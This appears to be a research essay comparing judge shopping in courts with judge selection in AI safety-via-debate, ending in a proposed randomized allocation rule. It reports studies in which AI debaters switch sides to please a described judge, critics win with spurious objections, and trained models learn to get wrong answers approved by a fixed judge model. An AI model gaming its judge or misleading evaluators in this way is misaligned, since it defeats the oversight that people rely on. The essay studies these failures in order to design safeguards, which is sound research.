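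In one case at the Inter-American Court, Peru appointed one of the eight judges, Fernando Vidal Ramírez. He alone dissented from the finding that Peru had violated Article 9, on the legality of criminal charges, but he joined the unanimous finding on Article 8(1). Choosing one judge of eight gives a party little control, but a say in the choice matters far more when there is only one judge.

Some American states let a party replace the judge once without giving a reason, a right known as substitution. The party usually has to act before the judge issues a first order, and the court then picks another judge at random. If a place has only one judge, a judge from nearby normally takes over. Parties in federal court have no such right, but Gouzoules discusses letting them remove a judge without giving a reason, called a peremptory strike, as one possible remedy for judge shopping.

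The four-judge court from the section on redraws shows how this would work. The plaintiff's chance of winning there is 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 or 0.2, depending on the judge, and a right to force out the first judge helps whichever side alone has it. Now suppose each side has one substitution and uses it sensibly:

- If the 0.9 judge comes up, the defendant asks for another.
- If the 0.2 judge comes up, the plaintiff does.
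- Neither side has a reason to reject the other two, since the opponent could still remove the judge it was hoping for.

The case always goes to the 0.5 or the 0.4 judge, with an average of 45%. The result is the same if each side strikes one name before the draw. When both sides have equal rights, the redraw lets them avoid an extreme judge but no longer helps either side reach one.

A strike would also have worked against the single-judge divisions. In the invented ten-judge district, a plaintiff who files with the favourable judge has a 90% chance of winning. If the defendant strikes that judge and the clerk draws a replacement from the other nine, the chance falls to 50%, slightly below the 54% of a district-wide draw. Judges would have to travel only when a party objected. But the replacement has to come from the whole district, because a neighbouring single-judge division might have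 an equally favourable judge. In a friendly lawsuit like the ones in Wichita Falls, neither side would use its strike.

*Strike Your Judge*, a trade blog post on JD Supra, argues for strikes by comparing judges with jurors. Courts assume that a juror may have a bias that nobody can prove, perhaps one the juror won't admit, so they give the parties some discretion to strike jurors. But they presume that judges are neutral except in extreme cases, usually direct conflicts of interest. A law degree does not seem enough to justify such a large difference in treatment.

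Another advantage of a right to strike one judge is that a party can use it without accusing the judge of anything or telling the court its reason. The Justice Department could not get its case away from Judge Tipton in Victoria, largely because it wouldn't call him biased. In Alabama, it took years to establish why some lawyers had dropped a lawsuit.

*Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* reaches a similar position. It observes that plaintiffs shop for favourable procedures as well as for a judge's known views, and it calls letting both parties do some shopping an uncomfortable answer but the only realistic one. In the earlier settlement example, a judge's costly procedures let the patent owner demand a larger settlement without changing the odds at trial. An accused company could not have had that judge removed for bias, but it would certainly have used a strike.

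However, strikes don't necessarily make verdicts more accurate. If the plaintiff in the four-judge court deserves to win, the 0.9 judge is the best of the four, and the defendant strikes that judge. Accuracy then falls from 50% in an ordinary draw to 45%. If the defendant deserves to win, the same strikes raise accuracy from 50% to 55%. A misleading AI debater would also strike the judge who knew the subject well enough to see through it, and the honest side could counter that only with its own strike.

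A party that appears often, such as a company with a hundred lawsuits, could also use strikes to influence judges. It could reject the same judge every time, until other judges noticed what sort of ruling had led to the strikes. Competition for patent cases influenced judges in much the same way, except that those judges were trying to attract cases, whereas here they would be trying not to lose them.

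### Letting both sides rank the judges

Competitive debate already gives both sides a say in who judges them. Under mutual preference judging, now established in American college debate, each team rates the judges before the tournament, and a computer looks for a judge whom both teams rate about equally. Some tournaments ask teams to sort the judges into a few categories, while others ask them to rank every judge, sometimes 150 of them.

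FGCCFL's *Mutual Preference Judging* sets out the rules one debate league tried in 2024–25. Each team had to rate at least half the judges A (good). It could rate up to half B (acceptable) and up to a fifth C (marginal), and strike up to a tenth. In a pool of 40 judges, that means at least 20 A ratings and no more than four strikes.

The league put equal ratings ahead of high ones. If the only judges available for a round were one whom both teams had rated C and one whom one team had rated A and the other B, the computer would pick the first, even though both teams preferred the second. The rule prevents one team from getting a judge it likes more than its opponent does, but in this case it leaves both teams worse off. Choosing the judge whose lower rating is highest would avoid this, because a B is better than a C.

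Teams can also rate judges tactically. If a team must rate many judges highly, it can give some of its top ratings to people who will judge only a few rounds. This fills its quota with judges it is unlikely to get, which makes it more likely to get the ones it really wants. Some college teams track which judges award high marks, and most choose judges by the kinds of argument those judges accept.

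Tournaments make that easy by publishing statements in which judges explain how they decide. In one, from a collection called *Judge Philosophies*, a first-year college judge asks teams making a type of argument called a critique to state their proposed alternative twice, and tells anyone worried about the judge's inexperience to "feel free to strike me". Debaters can use the same statement to choose a judge (a selection gain) and then to prepare for that judge (a tailoring gain).

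Some coaches dislike the results. Victory Briefs' *Teaching Weakness* calls the system an "oddly unquestioned convention" in national Lincoln–Douglas debate, a one-on-one high school format. Critics say that it teaches students to blame the judge when they lose and to look down on intelligent people without specialist training. They also say it has nearly split college debate between teams that argue about policy and teams that prefer to critique the assumptions behind the topic, with each group striking the judges the other likes best. Since teams rarely have to persuade a sceptical judge, their arguments become more extreme. The Brennan Center has a similar worry about plaintiffs who know they will get a sympathetic judge.

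The critics would instead let teams strike a small number of judges who are lazy, drunk or abusive, or who have a personal connection with a debater. Teams could then avoid the worst judges without being able to choose a panel that favors them, so they would still have a reason to learn to persuade different kinds of people. This seems clearly right for high school debate, where teaching that skill is much of the purpose.

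Defenders of mutual preference could answer that a judge whom both opponents rate highly is probably competent, since a biased judge would be good for one side and bad for the other. This is the best argument for mutual preference, but it depends on the teams caring about more than the next result. If they care only about winning, one team's ranking is the reverse of the other's, and the system can only find a judge in the middle, as the strikes did in the four-judge court.

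Even when both sides genuinely agree on a judge, that judge may not serve the needs of outsiders. College debaters on both sides like judges who can follow very fast, technical speech, and their ratings push out people who can't. Two AI debaters trained from the same model might also agree on a judge, perhaps one who is impressed by long and confident answers. Their agreement would be little evidence that the judge could spot a false answer.

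## Do AI debaters fit their arguments to the judge?

The tailoring gain is a concern only if debaters argue differently when they know the judge. Language models do, at least when they can choose which side to defend. This doesn't show that adapting wins them more debates, because a model can flatter a judge and still lose. Even if adapting does win debates, it may not make verdicts less accurate, since honest debaters can adapt too. Few experiments test more than one of these points.

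### Choosing a side to suit the judge

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, used questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who badly needs to pass. They first asked four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any for which a model's answer changed, which left 145 of the original 300.

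The researchers then told each model that its goal was to convince the judge, and had it choose which side to argue. They described the judge as someone likely to disagree with it. When a model had put doing one's duty above retribution, for example, they described a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. For comparison, they also had the models choose sides with no description of the judge.

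The models often abandoned their earlier answer when given a description, but rarely did so without one (p < 0.0001). This held both in debate and in consultancy, where a single model advises the judge unopposed. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched sides more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate, so the prospect of an opponent did not reliably keep models from switching.

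This is good evidence that models can adapt to a judge, though the experiment made it easy for them. The judge's description was in the same prompt as the instruction to win, and the researchers had written it to clash with the model's view. The result also covers only which side a model chooses to argue, and debaters can't choose when the organisers assign the sides.

The experiment can't show whether switching sides helped models win debates. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged every debate, and it was told to be objective, not to play the judge the debaters had read about. A model that changed sides to please a vindictive judge was therefore arguing before a neutral one. Carro and colleagues list the effect of this choice on win rates as an open question.

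All four models were more persuasive when defending their own earlier answer. Persuasiveness was measured with Elo ratings, which are used in chess to turn wins and losses into a measure of strength. In the debates where both sides wrote at the same time, each model argued both sides of every question, so no model could improve its rating by picking the easier side.

One side of a question may still be easier for every debater to defend. In one scenario, somebody offers a judge a large bribe to let a defendant go. The debater defending the bribe has the harder task and is usually also arguing against its own earlier answer. As the judge in these debates, Haiku chose the same side of a question about 84% of the time, whichever models were arguing. The apparent advantage of sincerity may therefore largely reflect a judge that shares the debaters' usual opinions. When GPT-5 compared individual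 arguments without knowing who had written them, it rated those that went against the writing model's own view as clearer and more relevant.

### How much a judge's starting belief matters

Knowing the judge helps a debater more if judges start with different beliefs and the debate doesn't change their minds. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics from a pool of 650 for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, and asked them to judge 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical masks at blocking aerosols, which even somebody who strongly believes in masks can misjudge.

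In the debates, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false. Each debate had three rounds, during which the judge could ask questions. In consultancy, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct half the time. In both arrangements, the models were not told what the judge believed. The results come from 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Debate: accuracy before and after | Consultancy: accuracy before and after |
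|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate was clearly better than consultancy for mainstream judges. For sceptics, its advantage was under five points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

After a debate, the two groups were about equally accurate. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out that debaters could benefit from choosing their judge, because the groups may have reached different verdicts. If sceptics mostly went wrong on vaccines and mainstream judges on masks, both groups could score 70%, and a debater defending a false claim about vaccines would still want a sceptic.

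Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wanted to study judges whose mistakes they knew in advance. They picked ten technologies that few people know much about and wrote a true and a false general statement about each, followed by ten narrower questions. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also think that American policy on them in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. About half the participants in each experiment held the false general belief. They answered a narrower question, read a debate on it between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. The debaters did not know what the judge believed.

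Debate raised these people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while consultancy left it at about 50%. The true gain may be smaller, because the debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing, and answering a second time could have raised its accuracy even without a debate. Still, two studies with different topics and debaters found that debate helped people who started out wrong.

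AI judges were much less consistent. The researchers gave each judge model a true or a false general belief in its instructions, then measured how often it chose the correct narrower statement. After the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 93% of the time with a true belief but only 8% with a false one, down from 13% before the debate. With false beliefs, GPT-5.2 also got worse, falling from 17% to 6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%.

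These figures imply that a debater defending the false statement before Claude Sonnet 4 would win 92% of the time if it could choose the judge with the false belief, but only 49% if a coin toss decided between the two judges. This selection gain of 43 points is larger than the 36 points in the invented ten-judge district.

However, a false belief planted in a judge's instructions is an extreme case. The instructions also told the judge to answer from the assigned perspective unless the debate gave it strong enough reasons to change its mind. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some judges may simply have been following the instruction to answer from that perspective.

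Judge models also differed in accuracy when nobody had given them a belief. After the debates, Gemini 3 Flash was right 96% of the time, GPT-5.2 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 79%. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% before the debates to 48% after them. A debater with a false claim would win about one debate in twenty-five with Gemini 3 Flash as judge, and more than half with Gemma. Whoever picks the judge model can strongly influence the verdict, even without choosing a model that holds a particular opinion.

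### Telling the debaters who is judging

Rahman and colleagues also came close to directly testing whether tailoring makes verdicts less accurate. They had GPT-4o play each human participant, using that person's age, gender, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. In one version, the debaters received this description and could adapt to it. These simulated judges were right 78.5% of the time in that version and 77.3% of the time when the debaters didn't have the description.

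So the debaters' knowledge of the judge did no visible harm or demonstrable good. If each figure is based on about 448 debates, as in the human study, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about two-thirds of the time.

Both debaters had the description. By the earlier formula, accuracy depends on the difference between what the honest and the misleading side gain from knowing the judge, so both sides could have gained a lot and the effects could have cancelled out. To find out whether adapting wins debates, a researcher would have to tell only one debater who the judge is, and then tell only the other.

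These debaters were also ordinary GPT-4o models following a prompt. A model that had practiced in thousands of debates before a particular judge would presumably use the information better. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which language models were especially persuasive in one-to-one conversations when they knew the listener's background, but those conversations had no opponent to point out what the model left out.

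Some persuasion requires no knowledge of the individual judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) studied 369 human judges and found that rhetoric aimed at common human biases moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it, whether or not that side was right. Hiding the judge's name would not prevent this, because most people share these biases.

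In the best-known earlier experiments with human judges, the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. These were Michael and colleagues' *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The judge had to work out what the text said, so a judge's values would have mattered much less than in a moral dilemma. According to Rahman and colleagues, neither study considered what the judges already believed. The two studies therefore show little about how debaters would use knowledge of a judge's beliefs.

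In their main results, judges did better with two opposing debaters than with one adviser, and human judges in the 2024 experiments were up to 88% accurate. According to Carro and colleagues, selecting debaters for persuasiveness also improved the judges' results in the 2024 experiments. Debaters who are better at winning can therefore make verdicts more accurate, at least when the text supports one side.

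### Training against a single judge

If one model judges every debate in training, each verdict rewards whatever convinced that model. Over many debates, the debater learns by trial and error what persuades the judge, even if nobody describes the judge to it. Patent owners in Waco got the same sort of knowledge from their judge's standing order and conference talks. Concealing the judge's identity before each debate would not stop the debater from learning this, because the judge is always the same.

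*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured the effect of adapting to the judge without an opposing debater. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote several answers to each school maths problem in a set and judged them without an answer key. Training made it more likely to produce the kind of answer it had accepted. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Almost all the additional approvals went to wrong answers, so in this experiment adapting to the judge made the judge's verdicts less accurate.

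Accuracy was so low because Zhou had the model answer without reasoning step by step, in order to see what happens when a model is often wrong. A short calculation shows why this matters. Let *c* be the share of answers that are correct, *r* the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The approval rate is then

*A* = *c r* + (1 − *c*) *f*.

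Since *r* and *f* can't exceed 1, *A* can't exceed *c* by more than 1 − *c*. A judge can overrate a model that is right 20% of the time by up to 80 percentage points, but one that is right 84% of the time by at most 16. When Zhou let the model reason first, it was right 84% of the time and the gap was about 9 points. Training against a fixed judge is therefore most dangerous on questions the model usually gets wrong, which are also the ones where people most need a reliable judge.

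Other experiments suggest that the problem comes from the judge rather than from training itself. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters became 5.4 points more accurate at arithmetic problems when the reward came from the answer key, but no more accurate when it came from a judge model. An even smaller model made no detectable progress with either reward, so a lack of improvement doesn't by itself prove that the judge was the cause.

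A fixed judge can also pass on its own mistakes. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, describe a judge that rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model trained on its verdicts then refused to name 98% of such capitals in new questions. When the researchers blocked the answer "I don't know", the model got 94% right, so it had not forgotten them. When the judge wrongly approved a single answer, the model only memorised that answer. A judge that is wrong about a whole kind of question does more damage than one that makes scattered errors, and changes in average accuracy may not reveal the problem.

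None of these models faced an opponent. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the effect of adding one in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The judge stayed the same throughout: the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. In the simpler version, the judge read the model's solution and decided whether the answer was right. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which attacked the solution and won when the judge rejected it.

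Without the critic, the judge's approval of the model rose while the model's accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the model's accuracy no longer collapsed after its peak. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with the critic, at 74.7% against 72.6% without it, while training with the answer key reached 77.3%. The stability is more valuable than the higher peak, because a developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

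The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it soon won on almost every problem, until the researchers limited its replies to 150 words. They now expect debaters to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues summarise, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The DeepMind researchers used harder problems and more capable models, which may explain the difference. On present evidence, an opponent can protect a fixed judge, but only if the rules keep the two sides balanced.

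Debaters that adapt to a fixed judge don't always mislead it. In another test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver's peak accuracy was similar to that of a solver trained without it. Solving the problem properly was apparently the easier way to win. But when the researchers weakened the judge and told the critic to mislead as well, the critic kept raising invalid objections and the judge accepted them.

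They also used the answer key to train a critic to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it was slow to learn to persuade this judge. If other judges are as hard to persuade or as inconsistent, an honest debater may gain less than a dishonest debater from practising before a familiar judge, and a fixed judge would then favour the dishonest side. The experiment only hints at this, because it didn't directly compare honest and dishonest debaters.

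### Changing, pooling and withholding the judge

Courts deal with a judge who attracts too many cases by bringing in other judges. Adding judges would also help in training if each model learned only the peculiarities of its own judge. Zhou tested this by showing the trained model's answers to judges that were not used in training. The table gives the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one training run.

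| Judge | Before training | After training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 25.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 24.8 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 19.7 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 15.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 8.8 points |
| Panel of one Qwen, one Gemma and one Llama, which must all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% | 11.4 points |

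After training, the model fooled every judge more often, including judges from other developers that it had never encountered. Zhou concludes that the judges share a blind spot. That seems right, but the increase for Llama was about a third of the increase for the judge used in training, whereas for the larger Qwen models it was nearly as big. Gemma's result is harder to interpret because Gemma already accepted three quarters of the wrong answers at the start. Replacing a judge with a larger model from the same family seems to achieve little, while a model from another developer may help somewhat.

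Using the panel to supply the reward made things worse. The panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and that of a Qwen3-14B judge that Zhou had kept out of the training rose from 56% to 85%. The model had learned to produce wrong answers that several judges would accept, so the held-out judge accepted more of them too.

In that experiment all three judges assessed every answer, so it doesn't test drawing one judge at random each time. But a model trained with such a draw gets the most reward from arguments that do best on average across the pool. This should discourage arguments that work on only one judge, while still rewarding those that exploit a weakness all the judges share.

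Changing how the judge worked helped much more than changing the judge. Zhou had Qwen3-4B write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was judging. It then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when Zhou only told it to recompute the answer and reject it if in doubt. This works when the judge can solve the problem, as Qwen3-4B did 97% of the time here. A weaker judge of computer code did worse with the same method because its own solutions were mostly wrong. Debate is meant for questions the judge can't answer alone. On a question of values, a judge who commits to an answer first may also become more attached to it.

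There are two further reasons not to apply Zhou's figures directly to debate. When a Gemma model was both writer and judge, approval became inflated in only three of five training runs. And none of these tests included an opposing debater, who Zhou notes might expose the errors.

Carro and colleagues tested panels on real debates, but the debaters had not been trained against those panels. People gained from voting. The share of small groups whose majority was right rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it, and from 46% to 65% when votes were weighted by confidence. Discussion after the debate did not reliably improve people's accuracy.

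Voting did not significantly improve the verdicts of AI judge panels, and enlarging the panels from three judges to seven made no reliable difference. When every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4 and most held the same false belief, a majority vote preserved the mistake. Kenton and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. They averaged eight verdicts from their judge for each solution, which evens out the judge's random variation but not its consistent errors. Holding eight hearings before the only judge in Amarillo would have the same limitation.

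Discussion among the AI judges helped only when the panel was mixed. With seven judges drawn from five models, accuracy rose from 58% after the debate to 64% after the judges discussed it (p = 0.006). With seven copies of the same model, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, which could be chance. In panels of identical models, a judge in the minority with the right answer was more likely to give it up than one with the wrong answer was to correct it. The reverse was true in mixed panels.

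The judges in the mixed panels were also given different ages, backgrounds and other personal details, so the benefit may come from those details instead of the different models. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting in mixed panels, though voting would avoid the pressure to conform. Their debaters argued fixed statements without knowing who was on the panel. A debater trained to win before mixed panels might learn to exploit errors the judges share, as Zhou's model did.

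## What would a sound rule for allocating debate judges contain?

No published work appears to compare judge shopping with the choice of judges in AI debate. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), earlier debate theory focused on what the debaters may do and how the judge should evaluate their arguments. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, study the rule that decides who has won. The closest legal comparison is *Parallels between AI safety by debate and evidence law*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion about which arguments a judge should hear. The rule proposed below is therefore inferred from court practice and research on peer review, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

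### How far the comparison holds

In court, a party that shops for a judge usually faces an opponent who would prefer a different one. In AI debate, the developer or researcher who runs the debate is the person most likely to pick the judge, and often controls both debaters.

Most choices of judge are innocent. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) tested several judge models on six sample debates, found that some consistently favoured one side, and then used a jury of six, with two copies each of three models. Carro and colleagues wrote their AI judges' beliefs into the instructions to study judges who start with false beliefs. Both choices make sense in an experiment, but a developer who wanted a particular verdict could use the same freedom to get it.

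*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer could use debate training to argue that its system is safe. A developer making that argument has an interest in how the debates turn out.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) points out that using one model for both sides has the advantage of making them equally skilled, whereas unequal skill is a common complaint about adversarial trials. But using one model also means that no opponent will object to the judge. Two copies of a model run by the same company resemble the parties in the Wichita Falls lawsuits, who were both content with O'Connor. Letting each side strike a judge wouldn't help, because the developer would control both sides.

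Repeating a debate is also far cheaper than refiling a lawsuit. If randomly drawn judges accept a claim 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of *n* debates ends in its favour is 1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>. For 20 debates, which a developer could run in minutes, the chance is 88%. But a developer who reports all 20 verdicts gives the public a measure of how much the result depends on the judge, which no court can offer.

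*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats debate as a way to label answers for rewards. Training needs many of these labels, so one eccentric judge does little harm, but a bias in the average judge affects what the model learns.

Debaters may be able to work out who a hidden judge is from the judge's questions. A judge who keeps asking about sample sizes, for example, is probably the statistician and not the nurse. Judges could question the debaters in the 2023 experiments with human judges, as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* notes.

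Finally, debate verdicts may not be open to appeal. The Supreme Court overturned the Victoria ruling on immigration enforcement after a year, but in training, a verdict becomes a reward almost immediately and changes the model that argues the next debate. Undoing it later would mean retraining the model from that point, so preventing a bad choice of judge is much more important than having a way to correct one.

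### The rule in outline

An allocator would run the procedure, meaning a person or organisation that neither owns nor trains the debaters. It would do the following, in this order:

1. Publish the judge pool, and the tests for joining it, before anyone knows the question.
2. Draw a judge at random for each debate, with a cap on any one judge's chance of getting it.
3. Describe the pool to both debaters, but keep the name of the judge from them.
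4. Replace a judge only for a conflict of interest on a published list.
5. Number every debate, including reruns, and count every verdict.
6. Publish a log of all the draws and verdicts.

An independent allocator would cost money and could slow down a developer who may want thousands of verdicts an hour. But software can draw the judges and log the draws, so the allocator's staff would mainly test judges and decide about conflicts of interest. Even that may be too much for a small research experiment, where a researcher could reasonably just publish the pool of judges and the number of runs beforehand.

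### Choosing the pool before the question

An allocator who sees the question first can fill the pool with judges who all agree about it, and a random draw from that pool then makes no difference. Brazilian law addresses this danger by guaranteeing a "natural judge". *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (2020) explains that everyone is entitled to a court and judge designated in advance under the law, and that courts therefore distribute cases at random among their judges.

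The pool should also cover every subject, to prevent the kind of move that patent owners made to Midland-Odessa.

Consistency is a poor test for admitting a judge. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that two AI judges in commercial use were very consistent but had a severe position bias, meaning their verdicts depended on the order in which they read the answers. A judge that always prefers the first answer will give the same verdict every time it reads the answers in the same order. The allocator can detect this bias by showing the judge each sample debate twice, the second time with the debaters in reverse order, and can reject judges whose verdicts follow the order. Norman and colleagues propose a minimum set of checks for AI judges.

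The number of sample debates also matters. A judge that decides by coin toss has about an 11% chance of getting at least five out of six debates right. If ten such judges apply, there is a 69% chance that at least one does this well. With 100 sample debates, a coin-tossing judge would almost never get as high a share right.

The allocator should record and freeze the exact version of each judge model. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) warn in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that changing the judge can change a score even when the answers stay the same. A developer who updated the judge halfway through a study could mistake the change in scores for progress by the debaters.

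The main drawback of this step is that a fixed pool may not suit the question. A pool chosen in January may include nobody who understands a virus discovered in March. The allocator could admit new judges on set dates and let them judge only questions submitted afterwards.

The sample debates in an entry test need known answers, and judges who do well on them may do worse on questions of value or strategy. No entry test can remove that uncertainty, but it can keep out judges who are careless or favour one position.

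### Balancing expertise and unpredictability

Some judges in the pool usually know the subject better than others, so the allocator has to choose between assigning the best judge and keeping the assignment unpredictable. If all the judges were equally good, it could give each the same chance of being picked.

Scientific conferences have the same problem when they assign papers to reviewers. The usual software scores how well each reviewer matches each paper, partly from reviewers' "bids" for papers they would like to review, and then picks the assignment with the highest total score. Reviewers can exploit this by bidding for a friend's paper, or by bidding for a paper they want to reject, a tactic researchers call torpedo reviewing.

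Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, proposed limiting the probability that any reviewer gets any paper. Their method first finds the best probabilities within those limits, and then draws an actual assignment. It carries over directly to debates. Let *e<sub>ij</sub>* be judge *j*'s rated expertise for debate *i*, and *x<sub>ij</sub>* the probability that this judge gets it. The allocator chooses the probabilities that maximise

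Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> *e<sub>ij</sub>* *x<sub>ij</sub>*

subject to these conditions:

- Σ<sub>j</sub> *x<sub>ij</sub>* = *ℓ* for every debate, so that each gets *ℓ* judges.
- Σ<sub>i</sub> *x<sub>ij</sub>* ≤ *k* for every judge, so that nobody judges more than *k* debates.
- 0 ≤ *x<sub>ij</sub>* ≤ *Q<sub>ij</sub>* for every pair, where *Q<sub>ij</sub>* is the cap.

This is a linear programme, a type of problem that computers can solve quickly even at very large sizes. The whole method took about 41 seconds on data from a 2018 machine-learning conference with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers.

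The allocator can't draw each debate's judge separately, because one person might then get far too many debates. Suppose two debates need one judge each, Ann and Ben can each take one, and each has a 50% probability of getting either debate. The algorithm tosses a coin. On heads, it raises Ann's probability to 1 for the first debate and lowers it to 0 for the second, and does the opposite for Ben. On tails, it makes the reverse changes. Each debate gets exactly one judge, and each judge still has a 50% chance of getting it.

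In larger problems the algorithm repeats this for one loop after another until every probability is 0 or 1. If it can move a loop by *α* in one direction and *β* in the other before some probability reaches its limit, it chooses the first direction with probability *β*/(*α* + *β*). The average change is then zero, so every pair keeps the probability the linear programme gave it.

AI judges can hear many debates at once, so the limit *k* hardly matters for them and the allocator can draw a judge for each debate separately. The best probabilities are then easy to find by hand. The allocator gives the highest-rated judge as much probability as the cap allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

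Take one seat and four judges with ratings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7:

| Cap | Probabilities, from highest to lowest rating | Expected expertise | Chance of guessing the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| ½ | ½, ¼, ¼, 0 | 0.85 | ½ |
| ⅓ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0 | 0.83 | ⅓ |
| ¼ | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0.80 | ¼ |

Capping each judge's chance of selection at ¼ therefore lowers expected expertise from 0.9 to 0.8, and the chance of guessing the judge from 1 to ¼. With four judges, the cap can't be lower, because the probabilities would add up to less than 1.

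Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the ratings mean. If they give each judge's chance of reaching the right verdict, a cap of one quarter doubles the error rate from 10% to 20%. Suppose a misleading debater who correctly guesses the judge lowers that judge's accuracy by *g*, and that a wrong guess has no effect. Accuracy is then 0.9 − *g* without a cap, about 0.83 − *g*/3 with a cap of one third, and 0.8 − *g*/4 with a cap of one quarter. Having no cap is best if *g* is below 10 percentage points, a cap of one third is best between 10 and 40, and a cap of one quarter is best above 40. Lowering the cap from one third to one quarter adds little protection and brings in the weakest judge.

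Nobody has measured *g* for debaters trained to exploit it. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, describing the judge to both debaters made no visible difference to accuracy. If *g* is close to zero, a cap makes verdicts worse whenever an honest allocator would have picked the best judge. The case for a cap then rests on the other danger, that whoever picks the judge wants a particular verdict. That danger seems to justify a cap when a developer's own products are at stake, but not in every practice debate.

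The loss of expertise also depends on how many good judges there are. With ratings of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, a cap of one quarter lowers expected expertise to 0.6. Recruiting more experts would then be better than drawing from people who don't know the subject.

### What conferences have learned

On the 2018 conference data, a cap of 50% kept 90.8% of the best possible total match score. Jecmen and colleagues also simulated a dishonest reviewer who bid only on one target paper. Under the standard method, the eighth-best match for the paper never got it without bidding but always got it by bidding, and even the hundredth-best succeeded more than a quarter of the time. The cap limited every such reviewer's chance of success to at most 50%, though it slightly raised the chances of some poorly matched reviewers because the draw included more people.

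Match scores are only a guess at how good a review will be. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) estimated the actual loss in review quality at two events that had used caps of about one half: a workshop with 95 papers and the AI conference AAAI 2022, with 8,450. It compared the reviews people wrote with those that an uncapped assignment would have produced. A review counted double if the reviewer had a 50% chance of getting the paper but would certainly have gotten it without the cap, because it also stood in for the times when the draw went the other way.

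The cap only slightly reduced quality, as measured by reviewers' ratings of their own expertise. Those ratings can be wrong, but the result suggests that the drop in match score overstated the real loss of quality. An allocator could use the same calculation to learn which ratings predict good verdicts without running extra debates, but only if it sometimes picks judges other than the top-rated one, because the calculation needs data on those choices too.

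AAAI has used this method in several years, and OpenReview, the platform that many conferences rely on, has offered it since 2021. In the table above, with a cap of ½, giving the two 0.8 judges ¼ each produces the same expected expertise as giving one of them ½ and the other nothing. A weakness of the linear programme is that it scores them equally, although the even split makes the draw less predictable.

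Xu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment*, fixed this by replacing *x* in the sum with a function such as *x* − *βx*<sup>2</sup>, so that each added bit of probability counts for less than the one before. With a small *β*, the best solution for the four judges is then the row in the table, ½, ¼, ¼ and 0. In their tests on conference data, this spread probability over more reviewers with little or no loss in match score.

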